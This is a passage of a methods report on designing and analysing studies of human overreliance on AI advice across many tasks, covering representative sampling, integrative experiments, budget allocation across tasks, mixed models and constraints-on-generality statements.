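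The type of task had little effect on refusals, far less than what the advisor would be allowed to do. Participants refused to consult any advisor in 11% of choices about the personal tasks and 13% of choices about the others. They refused to let any advisor act in 37% of choices for the personal tasks and 40% for the others.

Two yes-or-no dimensions produce four combinations, but Park and colleagues report results for only two groups of tasks. An apology bears on a person's identity but also affects whoever receives it, so comparing the groups can't separate the effects of the two dimensions. The comparison between consulting and acting is more informative because it uses the same six tasks for both. Participants also chose advisors without seeing any advice on the new tasks, so the study measured willingness to use AI rather than reliance on right or wrong advice.

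Even a well-designed comparison of tasks can show only the influence of characteristics that the researchers thought of varying. It also can't be used to estimate the average effect in a workplace, because the researchers chose the tasks to differ from one another, not to be typical.

### Sampling the situations of interest

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s that properly sampling situations may matter more than properly sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations are. In his "representative design", researchers define a reference class, meaning all the situations they want to draw conclusions about. They then sample situations from it or construct tasks that preserve its features.

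In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues defend this approach and explain Brunswik's objection that conventional experiments may artificially "tie" variables together or "untie" variables that normally occur together. Suppose that urgent cases at a hospital usually have short files. If every urgent case in an experiment has a short file and every other case a long one, researchers can't separate the effects of urgency and length. If they give half of the urgent cases long files, they can separate them, but participants will spend much of their time on cases that hardly ever occur. Brunswik preferred to keep the natural pattern and separate the effects in the analysis. That is difficult when the pattern is strong, because the data contain few urgent cases with long files.

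Holleman and colleagues cite work by Juslin and colleagues that used representative sampling to cast serious doubt on established findings about people's overconfidence. The choice of questions could matter because, if researchers favour trick questions, people will seem more overconfident than they are about the questions they normally face.

A random sample may contain too few AI mistakes to study overreliance. If the AI is right about 95% of a hospital's scans, a random sample of 40 contains only about two on which anyone could overrely. Researchers would need to include extra mistakes and correct for this in the analysis. A random sample can also miss uncommon tasks entirely. A type of scan that makes up 2% of the work has a 67% chance of being absent from a random sample of 20.

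Nobody has a list of all AI-assisted decisions. One practical substitute is a list that someone else compiled for another purpose. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used 30 tasks from a collection by Enke and colleagues, most of which had come from leading experts in behavioural and experimental economics. The tasks ranged from dividing money with a stranger to forecasting the stock market. The researchers committed to the whole set, so they avoided picking tasks likely to produce the effect they were studying.

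One study tested whether a chatbot that tends to support users' views pushes people further towards what they already wanted to do. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten tasks, saying which way they were leaning before some talked to the chatbot. On average, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite.

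In separate analyses of the 30 tasks, people moved closer together in ten and further apart in one. The threshold was lenient enough to produce about three false alarms if the chatbot had no effect on any task, so the single opposite result could easily be due to chance. A study of one of these tasks, picked at random, would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the average pattern.

These tasks represent what experts in one field consider worth studying, which may differ from what people ask chatbots about. The experiment can't show whether answering first reduces overreliance, because every participant stated a leaning before the conversation. Many of the tasks also had no correct answer, so overreliance is undefined for them.

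### Mapping the possible experiments

In 1973, Allen Newell complained that experimental psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature. They tested one yes-or-no hypothesis after another, but the answers never formed a coherent whole. Almaatouq, who also worked on both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, and five co-authors take their title from this complaint. They argue that researchers can't fix the problem by combining studies afterwards, because the original experiments differ in too many unrecorded ways. They propose integrative experiments, in which researchers plan from the start how the results will fit together.

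Researchers first define a design space by listing the features that might change the effect, such as the time limit, the number of cues, the AI's accuracy and the participants' expertise. Every possible experiment then has a set of coordinates, for example "12 cues, 30 seconds, AI right 75% of the time, novices". Earlier experiments get coordinates too, so researchers can see how they differ and which combinations nobody has tried.

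This seems to require knowing in advance which features matter. Dubova, Sloman and colleagues (2024) object in *Explore your experimental designs and theories before you exploit them!* that scientists in many fields are still working out which experiments and theories best capture what they study. Committing to one space too early could discourage them from exploring others.

Almaatouq and colleagues say in *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024) that the list of features can change. If experiments that match on every listed feature consistently produce different results, researchers should look for a missing feature. They can drop a feature that makes no difference. Almaatouq and colleagues also welcome a suggestion that researchers with competing theories draw up the list together.

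This reply is only partly convincing, because researchers can detect a missing feature only if it varies. If every participant comes from the same panel of online workers, the data cannot show that radiologists react differently. Researchers also have to repeat some combinations to distinguish a missing feature from chance, which leaves less money for new ones.

Once researchers have defined a space of possible tasks, they sample from it. Eight yes-or-no features give 256 combinations, which a large project might be able to test in full, but 20 features give more than a million. They can choose combinations at random or spread them evenly across the space. They can also use "active learning", where they run a few experiments, fit a model to the results and use the model to select the most informative experiments to run next.

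The researchers then model how the effect varies across the space, including at the many points they didn't test. Finally, they use the model to predict the results of new experiments, run those experiments and revise the model where it was wrong. Accurately predicting the effect of answering first for new combinations of time limit and AI accuracy is a harder test of a model than fitting the existing data.

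Baribault and colleagues had already used part of this approach to test a claim that cues affect people even when they can't consciously see them. They randomly varied 16 features of the original experiment across nearly 5,000 very small experiments. The cues had an effect only in versions where people could see them. No single experiment could have provided such strong evidence against the claim.

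Some critics think theory should come first. *The social sciences needs more than integrative experimental designs*, a 2024 commentary, welcomes the proposal but argues that researchers also lack well-specified, grounded theories. It treats better theories and better designs as complementary. Other critics point out that research on human memory has made steady progress with separate, theory-driven experiments.

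Almaatouq and colleagues respond that even memory researchers have trouble fitting their findings together, although they share standard tasks that make results easier to combine. They would judge a theory mainly by how well it predicts the results of experiments not yet run, and they admit that this makes the feeling of understanding secondary. They also cite simulations by Dubova and others in which choosing experiments at random was a very robust way to find the truth compared with several theory-driven strategies.

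Which side is right depends on where researchers want to apply the result. If a hospital's conditions fall within the space, an accurate prediction may be enough. If doctors converse with its AI and the experiments used only fixed recommendations, the hospital also needs some idea of why answering first works, which a model fitted to time limits and cue counts would not provide.

### A demonstration with 360 conditions

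The first large demonstration concerns public goods games, not AI advice. In these games, each player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally among the players. With four players and a multiplier of two, each coin contributed returns half a coin to every player. The group gains a coin, but the contributor loses half a coin, so selfish players contribute nothing.

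In some versions of the public goods game, players can pay to take coins away from others. This might deter selfishness, but both the punisher and the punished lose money. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) studied when punishment makes groups better off overall. They varied 14 parameters, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They tested 360 conditions in 180 pairs, and the two conditions in each pair differed only in whether players could punish one another. The 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions.

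The first wave had 160 pairs spread evenly over the space, generally with one group of players per condition. For the second wave, the researchers randomly chose 20 new pairs and ran 8 to 12 groups in each condition. They fitted their models to the first wave and tested the predictions on the second.

In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' coins. But groups' earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything. The effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on conditions.

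The 43% gain comes from the less precise first wave, which had so little data on each condition that the researchers had to group similar conditions into 20 clusters. In the second wave, the effects ranged from a 29% gain to a 44% loss. Even this range probably exaggerates the true differences, since the largest and smallest of 20 noisy estimates tend to be too extreme. Alsobay and colleagues attribute only 37% of the variation in the second-wave effects to real differences between conditions. Still, punishment probably helps in some versions of the game and hurts in others.

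Their best model explained 53% of the variation in how much groups earned with punishment in the new conditions. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%, that of 500 laypeople explained 5%, and no single forecaster beat the model. But with only 20 new pairs, the margin of error for the model's advantage over the academics' average forecast just includes zero. The model also used each condition's earnings without punishment, so some of its accuracy may come from predicting which groups do well with or without punishment.

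The most useful parameter for prediction, by far, was whether players could communicate. Longer games made punishment more effective, but only if players could chat. Researchers who varied game length without allowing communication would have concluded that length didn't matter.

MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) calls the study the first empirical demonstration of the approach. In it, Almaatouq warns that these games differ greatly from real settings such as vaccination, and advises policymakers to run an integrative experiment in the setting they care about.

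For research on reliance, the limitation is that all 360 conditions were versions of one game. The experiment shows that a model can predict results for new combinations of the game's adjustable features, but not that it could use data on hotel reviews to predict results for X-rays. Those tasks differ in ways that are hard to express as settings. *The Task Space* comes closer to addressing that problem because its 20 tasks were different activities, but it tested its predictions on only five.

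### Real cases and real budgets

Holleman and colleagues object that a design space will include many combinations that are rare or impossible in real life, and that researchers can't tell which ones from the space alone. Suppose researchers describe decisions with six yes-or-no features, which gives 64 combinations, and 80% of a hospital's decisions fall into four of them. A study that sampled the combinations evenly would assign only about 6% of its participants to those four.

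Almaatouq and colleagues agree that researchers who want to generalise to current conditions should sample realistic ones. But conditions change, and people can change them deliberately. For example, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs in an artificial online music market resembles everyday listening more closely now that streaming is common. This matters particularly for AI advice, because a designer may want to know how people would respond to an interface that no workplace yet uses.

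Researchers can combine the two approaches by sampling the space of tasks, collecting extra data on the common combinations, and then weighting the predicted effects by how often each combination occurs at the hospital.

Cost is a more obvious objection. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a typical experimental paper costs about $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in data collection, so a hundred papers would cost about $10 million. They suggest that one integrative experiment could cover the same ground for $2 million, even if it needed ten times the labour of one paper and ten times the data of all hundred combined. Smaller laboratories could share the software and the data.

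This estimate assumes that participants are cheap to recruit and that the experiment covers the relevant space. Alsobay and colleagues recruited their 7,100 participants online. The pathology experiment with the ten-second countdown had 28 participants, and few research groups could recruit thousands of pathologists, however much they paid. Researchers who study experts may have to settle for a small space or a few deliberately chosen contrasts.

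### Searching for tasks that break the theory

An even or random sample can waste money on tasks whose results existing theories already predict well. In *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) instead search for tasks whose results the current model of behavior is likely to predict poorly. They tested the method on sequence prediction, not on AI advice. Participants guessed 50 times whether the next outcome in a sequence would be 0 or 1, and four adjustable probabilities determined the kind of sequence.

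Godara and colleagues started with 100 people who saw sequences in which each outcome was independent of the last. They then repeated the following steps:

1. They trained a small neural network to imitate all the guesses collected so far.
2. They searched for the type of sequence on which the network would do worst compared with an ideal learner.
3. They gave sequences of that type to 100 new people.
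4. They added the new guesses to the data and trained the network again.

The first search selected sequences that almost always alternated between 0 and 1. A network that has learned only which outcome is more common will do badly on these, but people can notice the alternation. By the fifth search, the method was selecting a near copy of a type it had already found.

In total, 1,400 people each saw one of 14 types of sequence: the original type, five from the searches and eight chosen at random. Networks trained on types chosen by the search had much smaller worst-case errors in predicting people's guesses than networks trained on random types. However, this test favoured the search, because the networks trained on random types had to predict behaviour on the five unusual types without having seen them, while the other networks only had to generalise to random types. The search-trained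 network also did better on two extra sequences unlike those it had trained on, but the researchers had partly hand-picked those sequences.

The method would have to change to study reliance. Godara and colleagues assume that people do well on tasks where the model does badly, and that each search therefore reveals a new human strategy. But people often do badly with AI advice. A model that correctly predicted overreliance would score far below an ideal decision-maker, so the search would keep selecting tasks on which the model was right about people. It would make more sense to look for tasks on which competing theories predict different behaviour.

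Answering first may reduce overreliance because people stick to their own answers. If so, it should help less when they have little confidence in those answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some support for this prediction. In 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For example, a 50% chance of switching would fall to about 37% with one more point of confidence. The analysis covered only 27 participants, and the researchers did not vary confidence experimentally.

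Detecting fake hotel reviews would be a good hard test of the theory, because people working alone do little better than guessing. A task like this can be a strong choice when a theory predicts that the intervention will fail there, even though it is a weak choice when researchers pick it for convenience. Another hard test would be questions that people and the AI tend to get wrong in the same way, since people who stick to their first answer would then also be following wrong advice.

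If answering first reduced overreliance even on these tasks, that would weaken the explanation that people simply stick to their answers, but strengthen the case for using the format more widely. If it didn't, designers would know which tasks needed another remedy. A hospital couldn't use either result to estimate how much the format would help on an ordinary day, because the researchers would have chosen the tasks for being difficult.

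## Running and analysing a study across several domains

Suppose researchers want to know whether a one-line hint reduces overreliance. The hint appears under the AI's advice and identifies the fact about the case that least fits the advice, much like the message about unusual apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. It has to appear with both right and wrong advice, or it would reveal which advice is wrong.

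An illustrative study might test the hint on 13 tasks from five domains (medicine, lending, criminal justice, hiring and online shopping), with two or three tasks in each. One medical task might be to predict whether an emergency patient will need intensive care, and another whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. Each task would have 96 participants, who would each judge 30 cases. For each case, they would answer alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer.

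| Feature | Setting in every task |
|---|---|
| Hint | Absent or present |
| Time | No limit, or half the time that a pilot group usually took |
| Facts per case | 6 or 12 |
| Possible answers | 2, each correct for half the cases |
| AI | Right on 20 of the 30 cases |
| Pay | About $5, including a fixed bonus for each correct final answer |

The hint, the time limit and the number of facts combine into eight conditions, with 12 people in each condition of each task. Each person stays in one condition, because the habit of hurrying may persist after a time limit is lifted. The limit applies to both the first and the final answer, since Cao and colleagues found that hurrying people at different stages had different effects. The longer cases keep the original six facts and add six that are relevant but less important. The hint always points to one of the original six.

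### Separating pressure from domain

A cheaper study might compare a hurried medical task with an unhurried lending task, since that is roughly how the two kinds of work differ in practice. Suppose the hint reduced overreliance by 2 percentage points in the medical task and by 10 in the lending task. Two quite different explanations would fit these results perfectly:

| Reduction in overreliance | Medical, hurried | Medical, unhurried | Lending, hurried | Lending, unhurried |
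|---|---|---|---|---|
| If only pressure matters | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| If only the task matters | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The study has no data for the two middle columns, the only ones where the explanations predict different results. Recruiting more people would make the estimates of 2 and 10 more precise but would not help to choose between the explanations.

*Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) makes the same point about trials run in many clinics or schools. A comparison between types of site is experimental only if researchers can randomly assign the characteristic that distinguishes them.

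For time pressure, researchers could do this by picking seven of the 13 tasks at random and hurrying everyone in those. That would be a real experiment, but an imprecise one. Suppose that people's overreliance rates have a standard deviation of 20 points within a task, and that the hint's true effect has a standard deviation of 6 points across tasks. The estimate of how much pressure changes the hint's effect would then have a standard error of about 4.0 points. If half the people in every task are hurried, it falls to about 2.3 points, because each task serves as its own comparison. (It would be about 2.5 points if the influence of pressure itself varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 4 points.)

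Varying the pressure within each task doesn't show what causes any remaining difference between medicine and lending. With two or three tasks per domain, researchers can at least check whether tasks from the same domain resemble each other more than they resemble tasks from other domains.

### Making the tasks comparable

Someone who guesses at random will agree with wrong advice 50% of the time if there are two possible answers, but only 25% of the time if there are four. An overreliance rate of 50% is therefore chance level on a two-answer task but double that on a four-answer one. Every task in the design has two possible answers so that these rates can be compared.

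Setting the AI's accuracy also sets the number of errors on which people can overrely. If people's underlying tendencies to overrely vary by about 12 points, ten errors per person give a standard deviation of about 20 points in their overreliance rates. With only three errors, chance adds more variation and the standard deviation rises to about 30 points, so the researchers would need more than twice as many people for the same precision. However, having ten errors means the AI is wrong on a third of the cases, and people may treat a more accurate system differently.

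People's accuracy without AI is harder to hold constant across tasks, because researchers would have to select unusual cases to make every task equally difficult. It is better to record this accuracy in the pilot group. Guo and colleagues examined Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little from combining the participants' judgements with the AI's. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. A pilot study could have revealed this problem in advance.

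Payoffs determine what counts as a good decision. A doctor may reasonably follow doubtful advice to order a test, since missing a disease is worse than testing a healthy patient. If the bonus is the same for every correct answer, participants in all 13 tasks have the same incentive to be accurate, although some may still act as if medical errors were worse than other errors.

Researchers also need to report the same quantities. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 8 underreliance and 10 relative AI reliance. Definitions differ too. If someone starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and still ends up right, one convention counts this as appropriate reliance, another leaves it out, and a third calls it "beneficial under-reliance".

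A simple remedy is to publish eight counts for each condition of each task, one for each combination of right and wrong across the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Readers can calculate nearly all of the usual measures from these counts.

### Points, standard deviations and payoffs

Researchers can express the hint's effect in several ways using the same counts, and the choice can change which task seems to benefit most. In each of the two invented tasks below, the AI is right on two thirds of the cases, and the hint doesn't affect how often people follow correct advice.

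| | Loan applications | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance without and with the hint | 50% → 44% | 30% → 26% |
| Reduction in points | 6 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of people's rates | 30 | 16 |
| Standardised reduction | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gain in accuracy | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Largest possible gain from combining person and AI | 20 points | 5 points |
| Share of that gain | 10% | 27% |

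The hint prevents more errors on the loans, but the standardised effect is larger on the skin images because people there differ less from one another. The last two rows follow the approach of Guo and colleagues. Their baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own answer, whichever is better. Their benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case. The difference between benchmark and baseline, written Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the two answers.

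Guo and colleagues also divide people's losses by Δ. Write *R* for the benchmark and *B* for the participants' actual score. *R*ₘ is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to side with the AI as often as the participants did, but can choose the best cases for doing so. Then

loss from following too often or too seldom = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/Δ,

loss from following in the wrong cases = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/Δ.

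Measuring how often people follow the AI separately from whether they follow it in the right cases can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrest, accuracy was similar whether people answered before seeing the advice or saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first lost less performance by following the AI too often or too seldom, but slightly more by following it in the wrong cases.

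The main difficulty is estimating *R*, because few cases are identical. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming that a rational person could have known the correct answer to each observed case. In a two-option task, either the person or the AI must be right when they disagree, so this ideal decision-maker always chooses the correct answer. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the better choice for each group and check it on data they had set aside. A comparison between tasks should use the same limit throughout.

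Dividing by Δ is also risky when Δ is small. If the true Δ for the skin images were 3 points instead of 5, the hint's share of the possible gain would be 44%, not 27%.

For the 13-task study, the best main outcome is the reduction in overreliance in percentage points, because the number of options and the AI's error rate are the same in every task and a manager can use the result directly. The share of Δ is a useful second measure, because a large fall in overreliance is of little use if people also reject more correct advice. Standardised effects are mainly needed for comparison with meta-analyses.

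### Common measures over four medical studies

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied one set of measures to four earlier studies, with a reported total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In all four, the clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis.

| | Knee MRI | Heart ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
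| Clinicians | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final agreement with AI | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Self-anchoring | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The influence index is the increase in agreement with the AI after people saw its advice, corrected for chance agreement. Self-anchoring compares how often people who were initially wrong rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it. Automation bias compares how often people who were initially right gave in to wrong advice with how often they resisted it. The last two measures are odds ratios, so values above 1 mean the mistake was more common than the correct response.

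Final agreement with the AI is almost the same for the MRI scans and the X-rays, but the other measures differ greatly. The radiologists reading MRI scans mostly agreed with the AI from the start and rarely changed their minds, whereas the orthopaedists reading X-rays often moved towards its advice. Comparing only final agreement would not have shown this difference.

Campagner and colleagues call radiology, cardiology, orthopaedics and gastroenterology different domains. In this report, all four tasks belong to one domain, medicine, so the results are evidence that knowing that a task is medical helps little in predicting how clinicians will respond to advice.

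The studies don't establish why the responses differed. The radiologists were right on 79% of the scans without help, about as often as the AI, so they had little reason to defer to it. In the ECG study, unaided accuracy was 56% and the AI's was 70%. The studies also presented explanations differently. The MRI study added heat maps to half the cases, while the ECG study showed written explanations after a second decision and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. The X-ray results come from seven people judging 12 images.

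About 12,000 of the decisions come from the endoscopy study, so the combined results mostly describe endoscopy. Campagner and colleagues also calculate "appropriate influence", which is positive when people use advice better than chance would predict. It is −0.05 both for all decisions together and for endoscopy alone, but the simple average of the four studies is −0.21 because the MRI score is −0.59. A claim about tasks requires averaging over tasks rather than over decisions.

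The appropriate-influence score may not be fully comparable. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the clinician gets credit only for becoming more confident. Experts who are already sure of a correct diagnosis can therefore score badly without making a mistake. Campagner and colleagues describe no confidence ratings in the ECG study, so it is unclear how they scored these cases. They warn against blindly generalising their results and call for larger studies outside medicine.

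### One task per person or several

In the illustrative design, each person does one task, which keeps sessions short and avoids carry-over between tasks. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues provides some evidence that such carry-over occurs. However, every task needs new participants, which is expensive when they are hard to recruit.

A compromise is to give everyone a second task and base the main analysis on the first. The 13 tasks form 13 × 12 = 156 ordered pairs of different tasks. With eight conditions, covering every combination once takes 156 × 8 = 1,248 people, the same number as in the original design. Each task would come first for 96 people and second for another 96, and would follow each of the other tasks equally often.

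Researchers could compare the hint's effect on a task when people do it first and when they do it second. A clear difference would mean that results from people new to the AI may not apply to regular users. However, the difference would combine carry-over with tiredness and practice. To separate these, some people would have to do two rounds of the same task. Researchers should also tell everyone whether both tasks use the same AI system, since people may otherwise make different assumptions.

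At $5 per person, the second tasks would cost about $6,240. The researchers could add four new tasks instead for slightly less. The new tasks would reduce the standard error of the hint's average effect from 2.0 points to 1.8, and the second tasks would reduce it by about as much at best. If the researchers are not interested in carry-over itself, new tasks are the better choice because they cover more kinds of decision.

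### Dividing the budget

Each new task has a fixed cost *C* for preparing the cases, finding the correct answers and running a pilot. Each participant costs *c*. A study with *K* tasks, each with two arms of *n* people, therefore costs *K*(*C* + 2*nc*).

With too few people per task, the researchers waste money on preparing tasks that they measure badly. With too many, they measure a handful of tasks very precisely but learn little about others. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average effect is proportional to

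(τ² + 2σ²/*n*)(*C* + 2*nc*),

where σ is the standard deviation between people and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between tasks. This product is smallest when

*n* = (σ/τ)√(*C*/*c*).

Raudenbush and Liu derive the equivalent formula for clinics and schools, though their *n* is twice as large because it counts both arms together. Under the formula, a study should use more people per task when tasks are expensive to prepare, and more tasks when the effect varies a lot between them.

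If σ = 1, τ = 0.3, *C* = $1,000 and *c* = $5, with one unit equal to 20 percentage points, the best number is about 47 people per arm. The design uses 48 so that each arm divides evenly into four conditions. The table compares ways to spend about $20,000.

| Tasks | People per arm in each | Standard error of the average effect | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
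| 13 | 48 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 12 | 0.12 | 2.5 |

Nobody knows τ before the study, but a poor guess increases the standard error only a little. If τ were 0.1, the ideal design would have eight tasks with 141 people per arm and a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the 13-task design. If τ were 0.5, the standard errors would be 2.9 points for the ideal design and 3.0 for the 13-task design. Raudenbush and Liu suggest treating variances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 as small, medium and large, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A τ of 0.3 has a variance of 0.09, close to their medium value.

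If the participants are experts who cost $100 each, the formula gives about 11 people per arm. A budget of $20,000 then pays for only six tasks, and the standard error rises to 4.3 points.

Even the best design may be too small. If the hint reduces overreliance by 4 points on average, the 13-task study has about a 45% chance of finding a statistically significant average effect. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 28 tasks and $41,000. Raudenbush and Liu show that, with four sites, the chance of detecting an average effect levels off below 100% however many people take part. With the numbers here, four tasks and unlimited participants would give a chance of about 16%.

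The chance of detecting variation in the effect between tasks depends more on the number of people in each task. The 13-task study has about an 88% chance of detecting it. A study with ten tasks and 100 people per arm costs slightly more but raises that chance to 96%, while the standard error of the average effect rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 points. Researchers who care mainly about whether the hint's effect carries over between tasks might prefer the second design.

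### The mixed model

A mixed model combines fixed quantities, such as the hint's average effect, with quantities that vary randomly from task to task. Let *y* be the share of wrong advice that one person rejects in task *k*, so that a positive effect means less overreliance. Then

*y* = α + *a*ₖ + (μ + *u*ₖ)*H* + β₁*T* + β₂*F* + γ₁*HT* + γ₂*HF* + *e*.

*H* stands for the hint, *T* for the time limit and *F* for the longer list of facts. Each equals +½ when the feature is present and −½ when it is absent. The terms mean the following:

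- α is the average share of wrong advice that people reject, and *a*ₖ is how far task *k* lies above or below it.
- μ is the hint's average effect, and *u*ₖ is how far its effect in task *k* departs from that average.
- β₁ and β₂ are the effects of the time limit and the extra facts on overreliance in general.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are the amounts by which the time limit and the extra facts change the hint's effect.
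- *e* covers the remaining differences between people, including chance.

If μ is 4 points and γ₁ is −6, the hint reduces overreliance by 7 points when people have plenty of time and by 1 point when they are hurried, so the average of 4 points does not describe either group.

The influence of pressure on the hint probably also varies between tasks. A fuller model would let each task differ from γ₁ and γ₂ by its own amount. If the researchers leave out these differences, the margins of error for γ₁ and γ₂ will be too small, for the same reason that the margin for μ is too small in a single-task study. But 13 tasks may be too few to estimate so many kinds of variation well.

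Having only ten cases with wrong advice in each task causes a similar problem. If the hint's effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model will estimate τ at about 6.8 points when the true value is 6. Researchers can separate variation between cases from variation between tasks by analysing every decision individually and treating the case as a random factor too.

Researchers can estimate the average effect without the model by averaging the 13 measured effects, because all tasks have the same number of people. For experiments that sample many political issues, the political scientists Clifford and Rainey describe a simple estimator for the typical effect and a model like the one here for how the effect varies.

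### Partial pooling

The model is more useful for estimating the effect in each task. Suppose the hint reduced overreliance by 16 points in one hiring task, compared with 4 points on average. The 16-point reduction is the most extreme of 13 results, so it is probably partly due to chance, but using the average instead would ignore the evidence from the task itself.

Partial pooling is a compromise. The estimate for a task is a weighted average of its own result and the overall average, and the weight on its own result is

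τ²/(τ² + 2σ²/*n*).

With 48 people per arm, the weight is 0.68, so the estimate for the hiring task is about 12 points. With 12 people per arm, the weight would be 0.35 and the estimate about 8 points. The estimate depends more on the other tasks when a task's own data are less reliable.

Pulling the hiring task's estimate towards the average works well if the tasks are broadly similar. If the hiring task differs in an obvious way, for example because participants can check the AI's answer in seconds, this may make its estimate less accurate. The model should then include ease of checking, so that each estimate moves towards the results expected for tasks that are about as easy to check.

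### What two or three tasks can show

Many research groups have the resources to run only two or three tasks, which is enough to discover that an effect differs between tasks. Suppose the hint reduces overreliance by 12 points in one task and by 2 in another, with 200 people per arm in each. The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same study can't establish how much effects usually vary. Even if sampling error were negligible, the 95% interval for τ from three tasks would run from about 0.5 to 6 times the observed standard deviation. If the 13-task study found about as much variation as expected, its interval for τ would run from roughly 3 to 11 points. That interval is still wide, but it would rule out an effect that is practically the same everywhere.

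Agreement between a few tasks is also weak evidence. In the illustrative example, the hint does harm in about a quarter of all tasks, yet three tasks drawn at random would all show a true benefit about 42% of the time.

With only two or three tasks, researchers should treat them as fixed, report each result separately, and vary time pressure or the number of facts within each task. If time pressure weakens the hint's effect in every task, they have learned something about pressure in those tasks, but they still can't say much about others.

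### Predicting a task left out of the analysis

A manager who wants to use the hint on a new task needs a prediction for that task. If the 13-task study found an average reduction of 4 points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about −0.4 to 8.4. The interval for the true effect in a new task of the same general kind would run from about −10 to 18, because it also accounts for how much the effect varies between tasks.

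The researchers can test the model's predictions by leaving out one task, fitting the model to the other 12 and predicting the hint's effect in the missing one. They repeat this for every task and compare the predictions with the measured effects. Always predicting the average effect in the other 12 tasks would give a typical error of about 7.6 points. Predicting the true effects exactly would still give an error of about 4.1 points, because the measured effects are imprecise. A model that uses task characteristics can therefore reduce the typical error from about 7.6 points to about 4.1 at best.

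Unaided accuracy would be a natural characteristic to test, since the hint may help less when people have little idea of the right answer. With 13 tasks, the researchers should test only one or two characteristics and choose them in advance. Otherwise, one is likely to match the results by chance. They could also check whether the other tasks in a domain predict a task's result better than the average of all tasks does. If they don't, knowing that a task is medical, for example, adds little to the prediction.

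Leaving out all the tasks from one domain is a harder test than leaving out a single task, because two medical tasks, for example, may share unrecorded features that make each easier to predict from the other. The harder test is more relevant to a company that wants to use the hint in insurance, which the study didn't cover, but five domains allow only five such tests.

The most convincing test of whether findings carry over is to predict a result before anyone collects the data. The researchers could publish a predicted effect and interval for a fourteenth task and then run the study on that task.

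### Stating the limits of the claim

Readers often assume that a finding applies more widely than the evidence supports unless the researchers specify its limits. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose that every empirical paper include a statement of which populations its findings should apply to and why. The statement should cover the participants, materials and procedures, and any dependence on when and where the study was run. It should also distinguish limits supported by evidence from those that are only plausible.

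For the 13-task study, such a statement might read:

These results come from online workers choosing between two options, using 6 or 12 written facts and advice from an AI system that was wrong a third of the time. The average benefit should extend to similar tasks in the same five domains, but the hint could increase overreliance in some of them. The study did not include experts, people who use the AI every day or conversations with it. The hint's effect may change as people gain experience with AI advice.

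Authors may worry that modest claims will make their papers harder to publish. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay therefore want journals to require the statement from everyone, so that careful authors are not at a disadvantage. They also argue that the statement protects authors from embarrassment if the effect turns out to be narrower than readers had assumed.

A clear statement also helps when a later study gets a different result. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that researchers often can't settle afterwards whether a new study was close enough to the original to count as a direct replication. If the hint failed with radiologists, the statement above would show that the new study had tested a population outside the original claim. If it failed with online workers on similar tasks, the original researchers could not dismiss the result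 by pointing to a small change in procedure. Gelman goes further and regards all replications as conceptual, meaning that each tests the idea under somewhat different conditions.

In their proposal, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay recommend ending a constraints on generality statement with a standard sentence in which researchers report having no reason to believe that the results depend on anything else. That sentence would be hard to defend after a study of one task, because the effects of AI assistance have differed between tasks often enough to suggest that the results may depend on the task. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Guidelines and Examples for Writing an Effective Constraints on Generality Section* is more cautious and advises authors to allow for the possibility that future work will find further limits. After a single-task study, researchers could follow this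 advice by naming the task characteristic most likely to change their result, such as the time allowed, and proposing an experiment that varies it.
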